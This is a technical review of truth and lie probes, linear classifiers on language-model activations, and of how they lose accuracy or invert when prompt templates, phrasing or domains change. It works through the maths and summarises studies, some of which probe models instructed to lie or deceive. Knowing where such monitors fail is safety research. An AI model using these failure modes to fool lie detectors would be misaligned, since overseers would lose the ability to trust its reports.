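# Training truth probes for invariance across prompt templates and domains

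## Truth probes, prompt templates and domains

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to predict whether a statement is true. A researcher trains the probe by running text through the model, recording some of its activations, and fitting the classifier to them, without changing the model.

The obvious alternative to a truth probe is to ask the model, but its answer may be wrong even when the model can work out the right one. A model that learned to imitate human text may repeat a popular misconception, and one that learned to please human raters may give any answer the raters could not fault. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed looking for the right answer in the model's activations instead.

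Such probes often work less well on data unlike their training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie probes had an average AUROC (a ranking score, explained below, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Invariance training tries to close such gaps by making a probe give the same output when the wording or the subject changes.

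### From a statement to a score

The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." follows the pattern of *cities*, a dataset of true and false claims of the form "The city of X is in Y" from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token. The vector at one layer and one token is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, so this short sentence produces about 250 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers.

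A typical truth probe uses one of them, usually the one at the last token, here the full stop, because in models of this kind a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Marks and Tegmark also supported this choice with an experiment. They gave a model a prompt that ended with a false claim, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for a label. Then they copied in single activations from a second run, in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far each one pushed the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. The influential activations were at the city name, the last word of the claim, its full stop and the very end of the prompt. The full stop was a cleaner place to look than the last word, where the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether true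 or false.

The choice of token position matters a good deal when the wording around a statement varies, since the last token may be a colon or a marker that ends the speaker's turn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), moving one probe from the statement's final token to the end-of-turn token raised its score on the model's own answers from 0.63 to 0.90. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends defining positions relative to the template, because "three tokens from the end" can pick out a different token in each chat format.

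The probe multiplies each number in the chosen activation x by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b to get a score. The score is written w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights. This vector is the truth direction, and it is perpendicular to the flat boundary that separates "true" from "false".

### Two probes that learn from labels

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability:

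p(true) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −2.2 gives 0.10. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. Poulis and colleagues, like Marks and Tegmark, subtract the mean activation from every activation and then drop b, so the boundary between "true" and "false" passes through the origin and w alone defines the probe.

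The second common probe needs no optimisation. It takes the mean activation of the true training statements, μ⁺, and the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the line between them:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark called this a mass-mean probe; other work calls it difference-in-means. They preferred it because it can recover the exact direction along which truth moves the activation, even when other properties also affect the activation. Suppose an activation is the sum of a truth part and a nuisance part, x = tθₜ + fθ_f, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is some other property, unrelated to truth, that averages zero. In the difference of means f cancels out, which leaves w = 2θₜ. But if θₜ and θ_f are not at right angles, the score w·x still varies with f. Logistic regression reduces this variation by tilting w away from θ_f, which improves accuracy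 on data like the training data but means that w no longer points along θₜ. It can only correct for nuisances that vary in the training set. If every training statement has the same wording, training doesn't penalise a probe for being sensitive to wording.

The two probes classified statements with similar accuracy in Marks and Tegmark's larger models. They differed more when the researchers added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then label them TRUE. On a scale where 1 means that the model labelled them TRUE as confidently as it did true statements, the mean-difference direction from *cities* reached 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, while the logistic direction reached 0.13. Both probes remain standard baselines. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used them with the same formulas to detect deceptive answers.

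### Contrast pairs and probes without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needed no labels, in case humans could not supply reliable ones. They started from contrast pairs. For the question "Is Paris in France?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". Exactly one of them is true, and they could use that constraint to train a probe without labeling which one.

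The activations of the two texts differ in truth, but they also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and that second difference is large. So the method first subtracts from each "Yes" activation the mean of all the "Yes" activations, and does likewise for "No". The two groups then no longer form separate clusters. (Whatever difference stands out next need not be truth either, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) pointed out.)

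Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, then fits a probe of the logistic form, p = σ(w·x + b), to the centred activations. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for its outputs on the two members of a pair, it minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalizes the probe when its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies this term perfectly but is useless, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the constant 0.5. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and compares the result with 0.5.

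The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 0 to every truth and 1 to every falsehood also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe in whichever orientation scored better on the test set, which slightly inflates any probe's accuracy. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a critical replication, applied the same rule to probes with random, untrained weights and got about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This made 50% the wrong baseline for CCS, although CCS still did better than the random probes.

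The other unsupervised method has the long name of Contrastive Representation Clustering via the top principal component (CRC-TPC). It takes the difference d = x⁺ − x⁻ between the centred activations of each pair, and finds the direction of unit length along which these differences vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximises Var(w·d).

Pairs with w·d above zero go into one cluster and the rest into the other. At first sight variance has nothing to do with truth. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, supplied a rationale by expanding the formula:

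Var(w·d) = Var(w·x⁺) + Var(w·x⁻) − 2 Cov(w·x⁺, w·x⁻).

The first two terms reward directions on which scores spread out, which has roughly the same effect as the confidence loss. The last term rewards directions on which the two members of a pair get opposite scores, much as the consistency loss does.

In the 2022 experiments, the unsupervised probes CCS and CRC-TPC averaged 71.2% and 70.1% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Both did slightly better than asking the models directly, which gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, but much worse than logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations, which reached 83.7%.

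### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold score above which a statement counts as true. AUROC needs no threshold, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the two classes but ranks false statements above true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it.

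Accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly when the setting changes. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 1 and 3 and two false ones −1 and −3, with the threshold at 0. Accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Now suppose a new template adds the same vector v to every activation. Every score shifts by w·v, say 5, so the true statements get 6 and 8 and the false ones 4 and 2. AUROC is still 1 because the true statements still rank above the false ones, but accuracy falls to 50% because every score is now above the threshold. A single AUROC over both sets of scores is 0.81, so the result also depends on whether a paper computes AUROC within each domain or over all domains together.

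Something close to this happens with real probes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared compliance probes, rather than truth probes, across 20 domains. Mean AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but a threshold that gave 5% false alarms in its home domain gave 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile of the transfers. Moustafa and colleagues found a starker failure with deceptive answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, where a mean-difference probe reached an AUROC of 0.62 but caught none of the lies at the default threshold.

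Subtracting the new domain's mean activation corrects a uniform shift, and Burns and colleagues did this for every dataset when they tested transfer. The correction needs a batch of unlabeled examples from the new domain, and it assumes that each batch has a similar balance of true and false statements. It can't be used when only a single statement from an unfamiliar source is available.

AUROC can also help in choosing a layer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) chose the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC minus 0.5 was at least 95% of its maximum across layers. They had fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" was in the prompt, and trained probes only on easy questions with the name "Alice". On hard "Bob" questions, logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 75% of the gap in AUROC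 between untruthful and truthful performance. The mean-difference probe recovered 69%, ordinary logistic regression 68%, and CCS and CRC-TPC 54% each.

### Templates, paraphrases and domains

A prompt template is the fixed wording around a statement, so changing the template leaves the statement and its label the same. Poulis and colleagues presented "The city of Paris is in France" on its own and as "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", among other forms. A paraphrase rewords the statement itself but keeps its meaning, as in "Paris is a French city". EleutherAI grouped statements with nearly identical meanings into clusters and treated the variants within a cluster alike, whether they differed in the statement or in the template. Negation is neither a template nor a paraphrase, because "The city of Paris is not in France" has the opposite truth value.

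A domain is a group of examples with a common source, subject or task. *Cities*, the set of negated city sentences, and Marks and Tegmark's collection of Spanish words with English translations are each a domain. Burns and colleagues' ten datasets cover a wider range, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Domains can differ slightly or greatly, and often in several ways at once. Each of Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets has its own topic and sentence pattern, so if a probe trained on cities fails on Spanish vocabulary, either difference may be the cause.

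The meaning of "true" can also change. Marks and Tegmark studied only the factual accuracy of plain statements, not deception or the correctness of answers to questions. Other researchers count those as further domains of truth, and a probe may have to work across them too. An environment is a group of training examples that share a template or a domain, and the probe should behave the same way in every environment.

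Invariance training is based on the idea that a truth probe's output should not depend on phrasing, because Paris is in France however the question is worded. EleutherAI called this paraphrase invariance and compared it to practice in computer vision, where a cropped or recoloured photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat". If xₐ and x_b are the activations of one statement under templates A and B, and w is the probe's weight vector, the scores agree when w·(xₐ − x_b) = 0, that is, when w is orthogonal to the change that the template causes. A probe with all its weights at zero meets this condition but detects nothing, so every method must also push the probe to separate true statements from false ones. A probe that meets the condition may still track something other than truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, which also stays the same when the statement is reworded.

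There is no such pair of activations to compare between domains. The Paris sentence has no counterpart among Spanish vocabulary items, so a method cannot require equal scores on the same statement. It can only constrain whole groups, by requiring that one direction, and preferably one threshold, separate true from false in each domain, or that the activations of different domains be hard to tell apart.

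## How a template or domain change breaks a probe

A truth probe that works on its training data can fail on a new template or domain for three reasons. The change may add roughly the same vector to every activation, so that the scores keep their order but the old threshold is in the wrong place. It may change how some other property correlates with truth, so that a probe relying on that property makes errors. Or it may change the direction along which true and false statements separate. All three can cause the same drop in accuracy, but they need different fixes.

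### Activations that shift together

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found signs of a uniform shift in medical questions. They had a language model rewrite 500 US medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and casual internet prose. They trained logistic probes on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Mean AUROC was 0.775 on held-out textbook versions and about 0.10 lower on the other styles.

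The threshold was much less stable. For one model, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. That range probably overstates how far the activations moved, because each style had only 200 test items and a probe with thousands of weights tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. On average, the probabilities also differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34, and by 0.14 after the researchers refitted them to labelled examples.

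A uniform shift is the easiest failure to repair. Subtracting the new domain's mean activation usually removes it, and a few labelled examples are enough to set a new threshold. Concept erasure can remove the directions along which the training domains' means differ. Averaging over templates or penalising disagreement between paraphrases can make the probe insensitive to the shift if the training templates move activations in similar directions to the new template. We shouldn't expect any of these repairs to raise AUROC within a domain, because a uniform shift alone doesn't lower it.

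### A spurious feature that changes sides

An invented example shows how a probe can rank false statements above true ones. Let the label y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let each activation have only two coordinates. The truth coordinate has mean y in every domain. The spurious coordinate has mean c·y, where c depends on the domain. The spurious coordinate might represent how familiar a statement sounds, in which case c is positive in domains where the true statements are the familiar ones and negative in domains where the false statements are popular misconceptions.

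Now fit a mean-difference probe to two training domains of equal size, each half true and half false. If c̄ is the average of c over the two domains, the true statements have mean (1, c̄) and the false ones (−1, −c̄), so

w = (2, 2c̄).

In a held-out domain with c = −2, the true statements have mean (1, −2) and an average score of 2 − 4c̄. False statements have the opposite average score, so a negative value means that the probe scores false statements higher than true ones on average. The AUROC values below assume independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate.

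| Case | c in training | Probe w | Score of true statements in training | AUROC in training | Score of true statements, held out | AUROC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and −2 | (2, 0) | 2 and 2 | 0.92 and 0.92 | +2 | 0.92 |
| B | 2 and 1 | (2, 3) | 8 and 5 | 0.999 and 0.975 | −4 | 0.06 |
| C | 2 and 2 | (2, 4) | 10 and 10 | 0.999 and 0.999 | −6 | 0.03 |

The probe that fails worst on the held-out domain scores best on its training domains, because the spurious coordinate helps there. Pooled training works in case A because the two spurious relations cancel, which leaves no weight on the second coordinate. That probe would score true statements at +2 whatever the domain's c. When the relations cancel only partly, whether the probe works depends on the new domain's c. With c = −2, it classifies statements correctly only if c̄ is below 0.5.

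Pooled training fails in cases B and C, but only case B's training data contain information that another method could use. The spurious coordinate correlates with truth more strongly in one of B's training domains than in the other, so a penalty on differences between domains can reduce the probe's reliance on it. In case C the coordinate behaves identically in both domains, so nothing in the training data marks it as spurious. Paraphrases would help only if rewording a statement changed the coordinate. Concept erasure would not help in any of the three cases because the mean activation is (0, 0) in every domain, so there is no domain-identifying direction to erase.

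Negation produces the same inversion in a real model. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Activations at those layers have a strong polarity-dependent direction, with true affirmative sentences at one end and true negated sentences at the other. At layer 7, this direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for the direction that follows truth in both kinds of sentence. If the two directions are roughly at right angles, c is about √3.8 ≈ 1.9 for affirmative sentences and −1.9 for negated ones, close to the invented values.

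The two shares were about equal at layer 12, and in deeper layers the general truth direction had the larger share. A probe trained on the same sentences at those layers also worked on negated sentences. In this case, moving the probe to a deeper layer fixed it without invariance training.

Another inversion appears in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which compares several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on their own kind of data, but one trained on a set called "expectation-inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on five other types of truth. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them, so there was a direction that worked on every set, but training on one set had not found it. Because every set had contributed training data, this was not an out-of-distribution test.

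### A truth direction that turns

In the invented example, the truth coordinate was the same in every domain. Suppose instead that the truth direction in the new domain is at an angle θ to the one in the training domain. The gap between the old probe's scores for true and false statements is then multiplied by cos θ. At 60° the gap is half its original size, at 90° it is zero, and beyond 90° the probe scores false statements higher than true ones.

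Evidence suggests that truth directions change with the prompt template and the task. Poulis and colleagues found very different directions under different templates, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports little similarity between probes trained on different tasks.

But two probes can differ even when the underlying truth direction is the same. In the invented example, a mean-difference probe trained only on a domain with c = 2 is (2, 4), and one trained only on a domain with c = −0.5 is (2, −1). These probes are at right angles, since 2·2 + 4·(−1) = 0, even though the truth coordinate is identical in both domains. Low similarity between separately trained probes may therefore come from a changed spurious feature, a rotated truth direction, or both.

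High scores after training on pooled domains do not show that a probe will generalize to a new one. If truth lies along perpendicular directions in two domains, a mean-difference probe trained on both points along the sum of those directions. It separates true from false in both domains, but there is no reason to expect it to work in a third. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training is much more informative.

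If the truth directions in different domains share a component, training on many datasets or penalising differences between domains may recover it, though the resulting probe may do worse in each domain than a probe trained on that domain. Averaging over templates can likewise recover a component shared by directions that change with the wording. If the directions in different domains share no component, no single linear probe will work in an unseen domain, and the practical alternative is to collect labels there and train a separate probe.

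### How much probes lose

The loss can be large when the domains involve different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly. These classifiers closely resemble truth probes, but they use individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward network, from all layers at once. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activity by the length of the weight vector that carries its output to the rest of the model. This gave hundreds of thousands of features per question, and a logistic regression with a penalty on non-zero weights selected a small set of them.

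They trained a separate classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six, in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The domains were general trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. Mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap was at least 0.16 in every model. The averages over the five models were:

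| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

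Code was hard even for classifiers trained on it, but the gap remains when code is excluded, with averages of 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them. Law and science were the only pair with substantial transfer.

Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, which would be a version of the turned direction, but two of their other results make this less certain. When they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both, so a different set of neurons need not mean a different mechanism. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that they accompany errors but do little to cause them.

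Some transfers were inverted. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. The researchers took this as evidence of opposed mechanisms in the two domains, which seems too strong. The classifier reached only 0.563 on code itself, and in the other four models this transfer averaged about 0.58. The test sets were also small, with 26 to 264 examples each. A spurious feature could cause the same inversion. For example, if a model overuses one answer option, neurons that track its choice will predict its errors, and the relation can reverse in a task where that option is usually right. Each classifier was trained on a single domain, so the results do not show how well training on pooled domains would have worked.

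Losses are smaller between similar datasets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, transferred three hallucination detectors between four question-answering datasets. AUROC fell by an average of 8.61% for their own detector and 10.18% for SAPLMA, an earlier classifier trained on activations. It fell by an average of 11.67% for a semantic entropy probe, which learns to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. The corresponding fall in the hallucination-neuron study was about 28%.

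The ICR probe replaces an activation of about 4,000 numbers with a single number per layer. That number measures how closely the layer's update to the activations follows its attention to earlier tokens, rather than adding material from the feed-forward network. Zhang and colleagues attributed the smaller loss to the stability of these numbers, whose averages at each layer were similar across the four datasets. Stable averages protect a probe against a shift, but a feature's relation to truth can still change when its average doesn't. In the invented example, the spurious coordinate averages zero in every domain and still inverts the probe's verdict.

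Changing the dataset usually changes the subject, the style and the way the wrong answers were written at the same time. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Moving to unseen medical specialties lowered AUROC by only 0.03, compared with about 0.10 for a change in writing style. Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format without changing the answers did not improve AUROC, which was 0.559 compared with 0.561 for the originals.

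After ruling out other explanations, the researchers suspected that the problem was how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. When the language model that produced the training data rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the same probe reached 0.727. This fits their suspicion, but the probe may also have picked up traces of the rewriting model's style, a spurious feature of the training data.

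A change of domain does not always hurt a probe's performance. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU. Clean statements from another domain can apparently be better training data than harder examples from the target domain.

The idea that more varied training might solve the problem goes back at least to *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), who trained probes to detect claims that a source text did not support, in news summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of unsupported responses that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on that task scored 0.86. One trained on dialogue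 scored 0.71, no better than flagging responses at random at the rate that maximizes F1, and one trained on summaries scored 0.06. Part of that last drop may come from a poorly set threshold for flagging, since F1 depends on the threshold and unsupported claims were about half as common in the summaries.

Training on summaries and dialogue together gave 0.71, the same as training on dialogue alone. CH-Wang and colleagues suggested that training on many more tasks might reveal a consistent signal, but said one might not exist.

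In the invented example, adding domains helps only if their spurious relations tend to cancel out. If the values of c vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 2, their average c̄ has a standard deviation of 1.4 with two training domains and 0.5 with sixteen. But if the values vary around 1 because the datasets were built in similar ways, c̄ stays near 1, and true statements in the held-out domain score about −2 no matter how many domains the researcher adds.

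## Averaging over prompt templates

Adding templates is easier than adding domains, because a researcher can put the same labelled statement into any number of templates. "Averaging over templates" can refer to any of four operations, which remove different errors.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Error it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each template's mean | A batch of activations from one template | The same activations, centred on zero | A shift that the template adds to every activation |
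| Training on many templates | Labelled activations from several templates | One probe | Reliance on features that predict truth under only some templates |
| Averaging activations | One statement's activations under k templates | One activation | Effects of wording that differ between templates |
| Averaging scores | One statement's k scores | One score | The same effects, and errors of single probes if each template has its own |

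Averaging activations or scores takes k runs of the model for every statement tested. A probe trained on many templates needs only one run.

### Subtracting each template's mean

Burns and colleagues centred each template separately and trained on all of a dataset's templates together. They used about nine templates per dataset, mostly adapted from an existing collection. For news articles, one template had a question about the topic and another had a question about which section of a newspaper would carry the article, each ending with the proposed answer.

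Within each template, they subtracted separate means for the two answers, as in the basic CCS method. They also rescaled the activations by their average length so that templates with larger activations wouldn't count for more, but they considered this less important.

Removing a template's uniform shift v matters during training as well as testing. If true statements were more common under one template than another, v would help predict the label, and a probe trained on uncentred activations would learn to use it.

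The subtraction removes v without also shifting the truth signal only when the batch contains as many true statements as false ones. Suppose that, apart from v, true statements are at θ and false ones at −θ, and that 80% of the batch is true. The mean then includes 0.6θ, so centring moves the true statements to 0.4θ and the false ones to −1.6θ. If the scores are noisy, a threshold at zero misclassifies more true statements than false ones. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset, so their tests avoided this problem.

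The accuracy of CCS varied less between templates than the accuracy of direct questions to the model. The standard deviation averaged 3.2 percentage points for CCS, 2.4 for logistic regression, and 6.1 for direct questions, even after correcting for bias towards one answer. These figures compare probing with asking, so they don't show that training on many templates made the probes stable. When the researchers trained CCS on a single template per dataset and tested it on all the templates, it often did well, even with few examples. The other templates may therefore have added little, although the researchers had chosen the template on which direct questions were most accurate.

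Burns and colleagues reported accuracy averaged over templates, which is different from averaging the scores that one statement receives under several templates. Averaging accuracies summarises how well the probe did but can't correct any of its answers.

### Training on many templates

If every template contributes the same number of true and false statements, the pooled mean-difference probe is the average of the probes for the individual templates:

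w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k) / k.

Averaging over templates partly cancels the components that point in different directions under different templates and keeps the component that the templates share. Logistic regression trained on several templates can do more than average, because sensitivity to wording raises its training loss.

Averaging each statement's activations across templates before training doesn't change the mean-difference probe if every statement appears under every template. But it weakens the pressure on logistic regression to become insensitive to wording, because much of the effect of wording has already cancelled in the averages. A logistic regression probe trained this way may do worse on a statement that comes in a single template, so it makes sense to use it only on averaged activations.

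Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 to detect whether a system prompt had asked the model for honest or false answers. For each model, one probe trained only on plain answers, and another also trained on answers in the style of a pirate, a formal academic, a robot and a poet. On four styles that neither probe had seen in training, the added styles raised mean AUROC from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 in the 27B model.

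Most of this gain came from two of the four styles. In the larger model, AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932 on sarcastic answers and from 0.902 to 0.999 on Shakespearean ones. The plain probe already scored at least 0.989 on childlike answers and slang. The probe with varied training also had more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

Kumar presented the result as a recovery from collapse because a plain probe on the larger model had earlier averaged only 0.485 over all eight styles. But that probe used layer 27, and the comparison used layer 34, where a plain probe averaged about 0.92 over the same styles. So most of the recovery came from changing the layer.

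Kumar's probes seem to detect the instruction to lie, as Kumar acknowledged. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions, and the plain probes detected these examples as well as they detected real lies. The gain may therefore not carry over to probes for the truth of a statement.

### Averaging activations or scores

For a single linear probe, averaging activations and averaging scores give the same result. If x₁ to x_k are one statement's activations under k templates and x̄ is their average, then

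w·x̄ + b = [(w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·x_k + b)] / k.

Averaging probabilities can give a different verdict from averaging scores. Scores of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 have a mean of 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58, so the verdict is "true". The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.45, so the verdict is "false". Averaging probabilities limits the influence of one extreme score. EleutherAI averaged scores with VINC-S, its successor to CCS.

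Averaging scores, unlike averaging activations, also allows a separate probe for each template. This could help if the truth direction changes with the template, because each probe can use the direction that works for its own template. The scores need a common scale, or the probe with the largest weights will dominate the average.

An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* illustrates a risk of using separate probes. A system prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructed it to tell an ally the truth about the bit and to lie about it to a rival. The instruction had 15 versions. The experiment trained probes to detect the true bit using only conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals.

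A single probe, trained under one version and left unchanged, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 versions. Training a new probe for each version gave a range of 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly. An average over separate probes could therefore include several that tend to rank false statements above true ones, and this would not show in their accuracy on data like their training data. The failure appeared when the model switched from telling the truth to lying, so changing the template between ordinary statements may be less risky.

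### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that the score a statement receives under template i has an error eᵢ, with variance s² for every template and correlation r between any two. The average of k errors has variance

(1/k²)[k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

With ten templates and r = 0.3, this is s²(0.3 + 0.07) = 0.37s². A hundred templates would reduce it only to 0.307s², because averaging does not remove the error that templates share. If r = 0.8, it is still 0.82s² with ten templates.

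The effect on AUROC depends heavily on r. If true statements score +1 on average and false ones −1, with normally distributed errors and s = 1, a single template gives an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging over ten templates raises it to 0.99 when r = 0.3, but only to 0.94 when r = 0.8.

If all statements go through the same templates, a template's uniform shift adds the same amount to every average score, so it is not part of the error in this calculation.

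Properties of the statement rather than its wording, such as how familiar the claim is, are likely to cause errors that are shared across templates. If such a property makes the probe rank false statements above true ones, averaging makes the ranking worse. In case B of the invented example with a truth coordinate and a spurious coordinate, true statements in the held-out domain had an average score of −4 and false ones +4, and AUROC was 0.06. If averaging over ten templates leaves these averages unchanged and reduces the variance around them to 0.37 of its original value, AUROC falls to 0.005.

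The benefit of averaging therefore depends mainly on r, the correlation between a probe's errors under different templates. Researchers could estimate r by testing one probe on the same statements under several templates. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, using a different pair of system prompts for each probe. One prompt in each pair asked for honesty and the other for some kind of deception, such as evasion or forgery. Within one group of six probes, the probes' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. These correlations don't measure r, because probes that detect deception correctly will also agree with each other. Still, they suggest that prompts with quite different wording can produce nearly the same probe, and that averaging those six would add little.

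Across 2,000 of the probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. The prompts differed in meaning as well as wording, so wording alone explained less than 70.6%.

Natarajan and colleagues then tried to find the best single prompt pair. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised mean AUROC over ten test datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the test labels to pick the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They suggested combining several probes but left this to future work, so their results don't show how much averaging would help.

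### Which templates to average over

The variance formula treats all templates as interchangeable, with the same correlation between any two. The experiments of Poulis and colleagues suggest that templates instead fall into families. They tested four models, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. There were nine tasks:

- Three tasks required only factual retrieval: a plain statement about a city, a negated one, and two statements joined by "and".
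- Three asked for counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list.
- Three used equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

Each statement appeared either on its own or between an instruction and the word "Answer:". One instruction was "Is the following correct?" and another asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE. Two more asked whether the model could evaluate the truthfulness of a statement or the correctness of an equation. The researchers trained a separate logistic probe for each task, template and layer, and compared the probes' truth directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

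In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for the bare statement and for "Is the following correct?" were almost orthogonal on the factual retrieval tasks. On counting and arithmetic, they were dissimilar in early and middle layers but became more alike in the last ones. The directions from different instructions were closely aligned with one another.

A probe can still work under the other template even if the two templates' probe directions are nearly orthogonal. When probes trained on the bare statement were tested under "Is the following correct?", their AUROC fell sharply only at certain layers on simple and negated city statements. It fell more consistently on the counting tasks, and on arithmetic it fell without collapsing. Two orthogonal probes can both work because many directions in a model's activations may separate true from false. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did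 Not Find* reports more than 20 mutually orthogonal probes with similar accuracy on most datasets. Where AUROC did fall, subtracting the template's mean would not have restored it, because a uniform shift does not change AUROC within a template.

Adding an instruction also usually improved how well probes transferred from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation equations without an instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the factual retrieval tasks. This rose to 1.0 when both the equations and the facts came with an instruction. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. Probes trained on three-operation equations improved similarly, except under "Is the following correct?", where their AUROC was only 0.59 on the equations themselves. The instruction worded specifically for equations helped less than the general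 ones.

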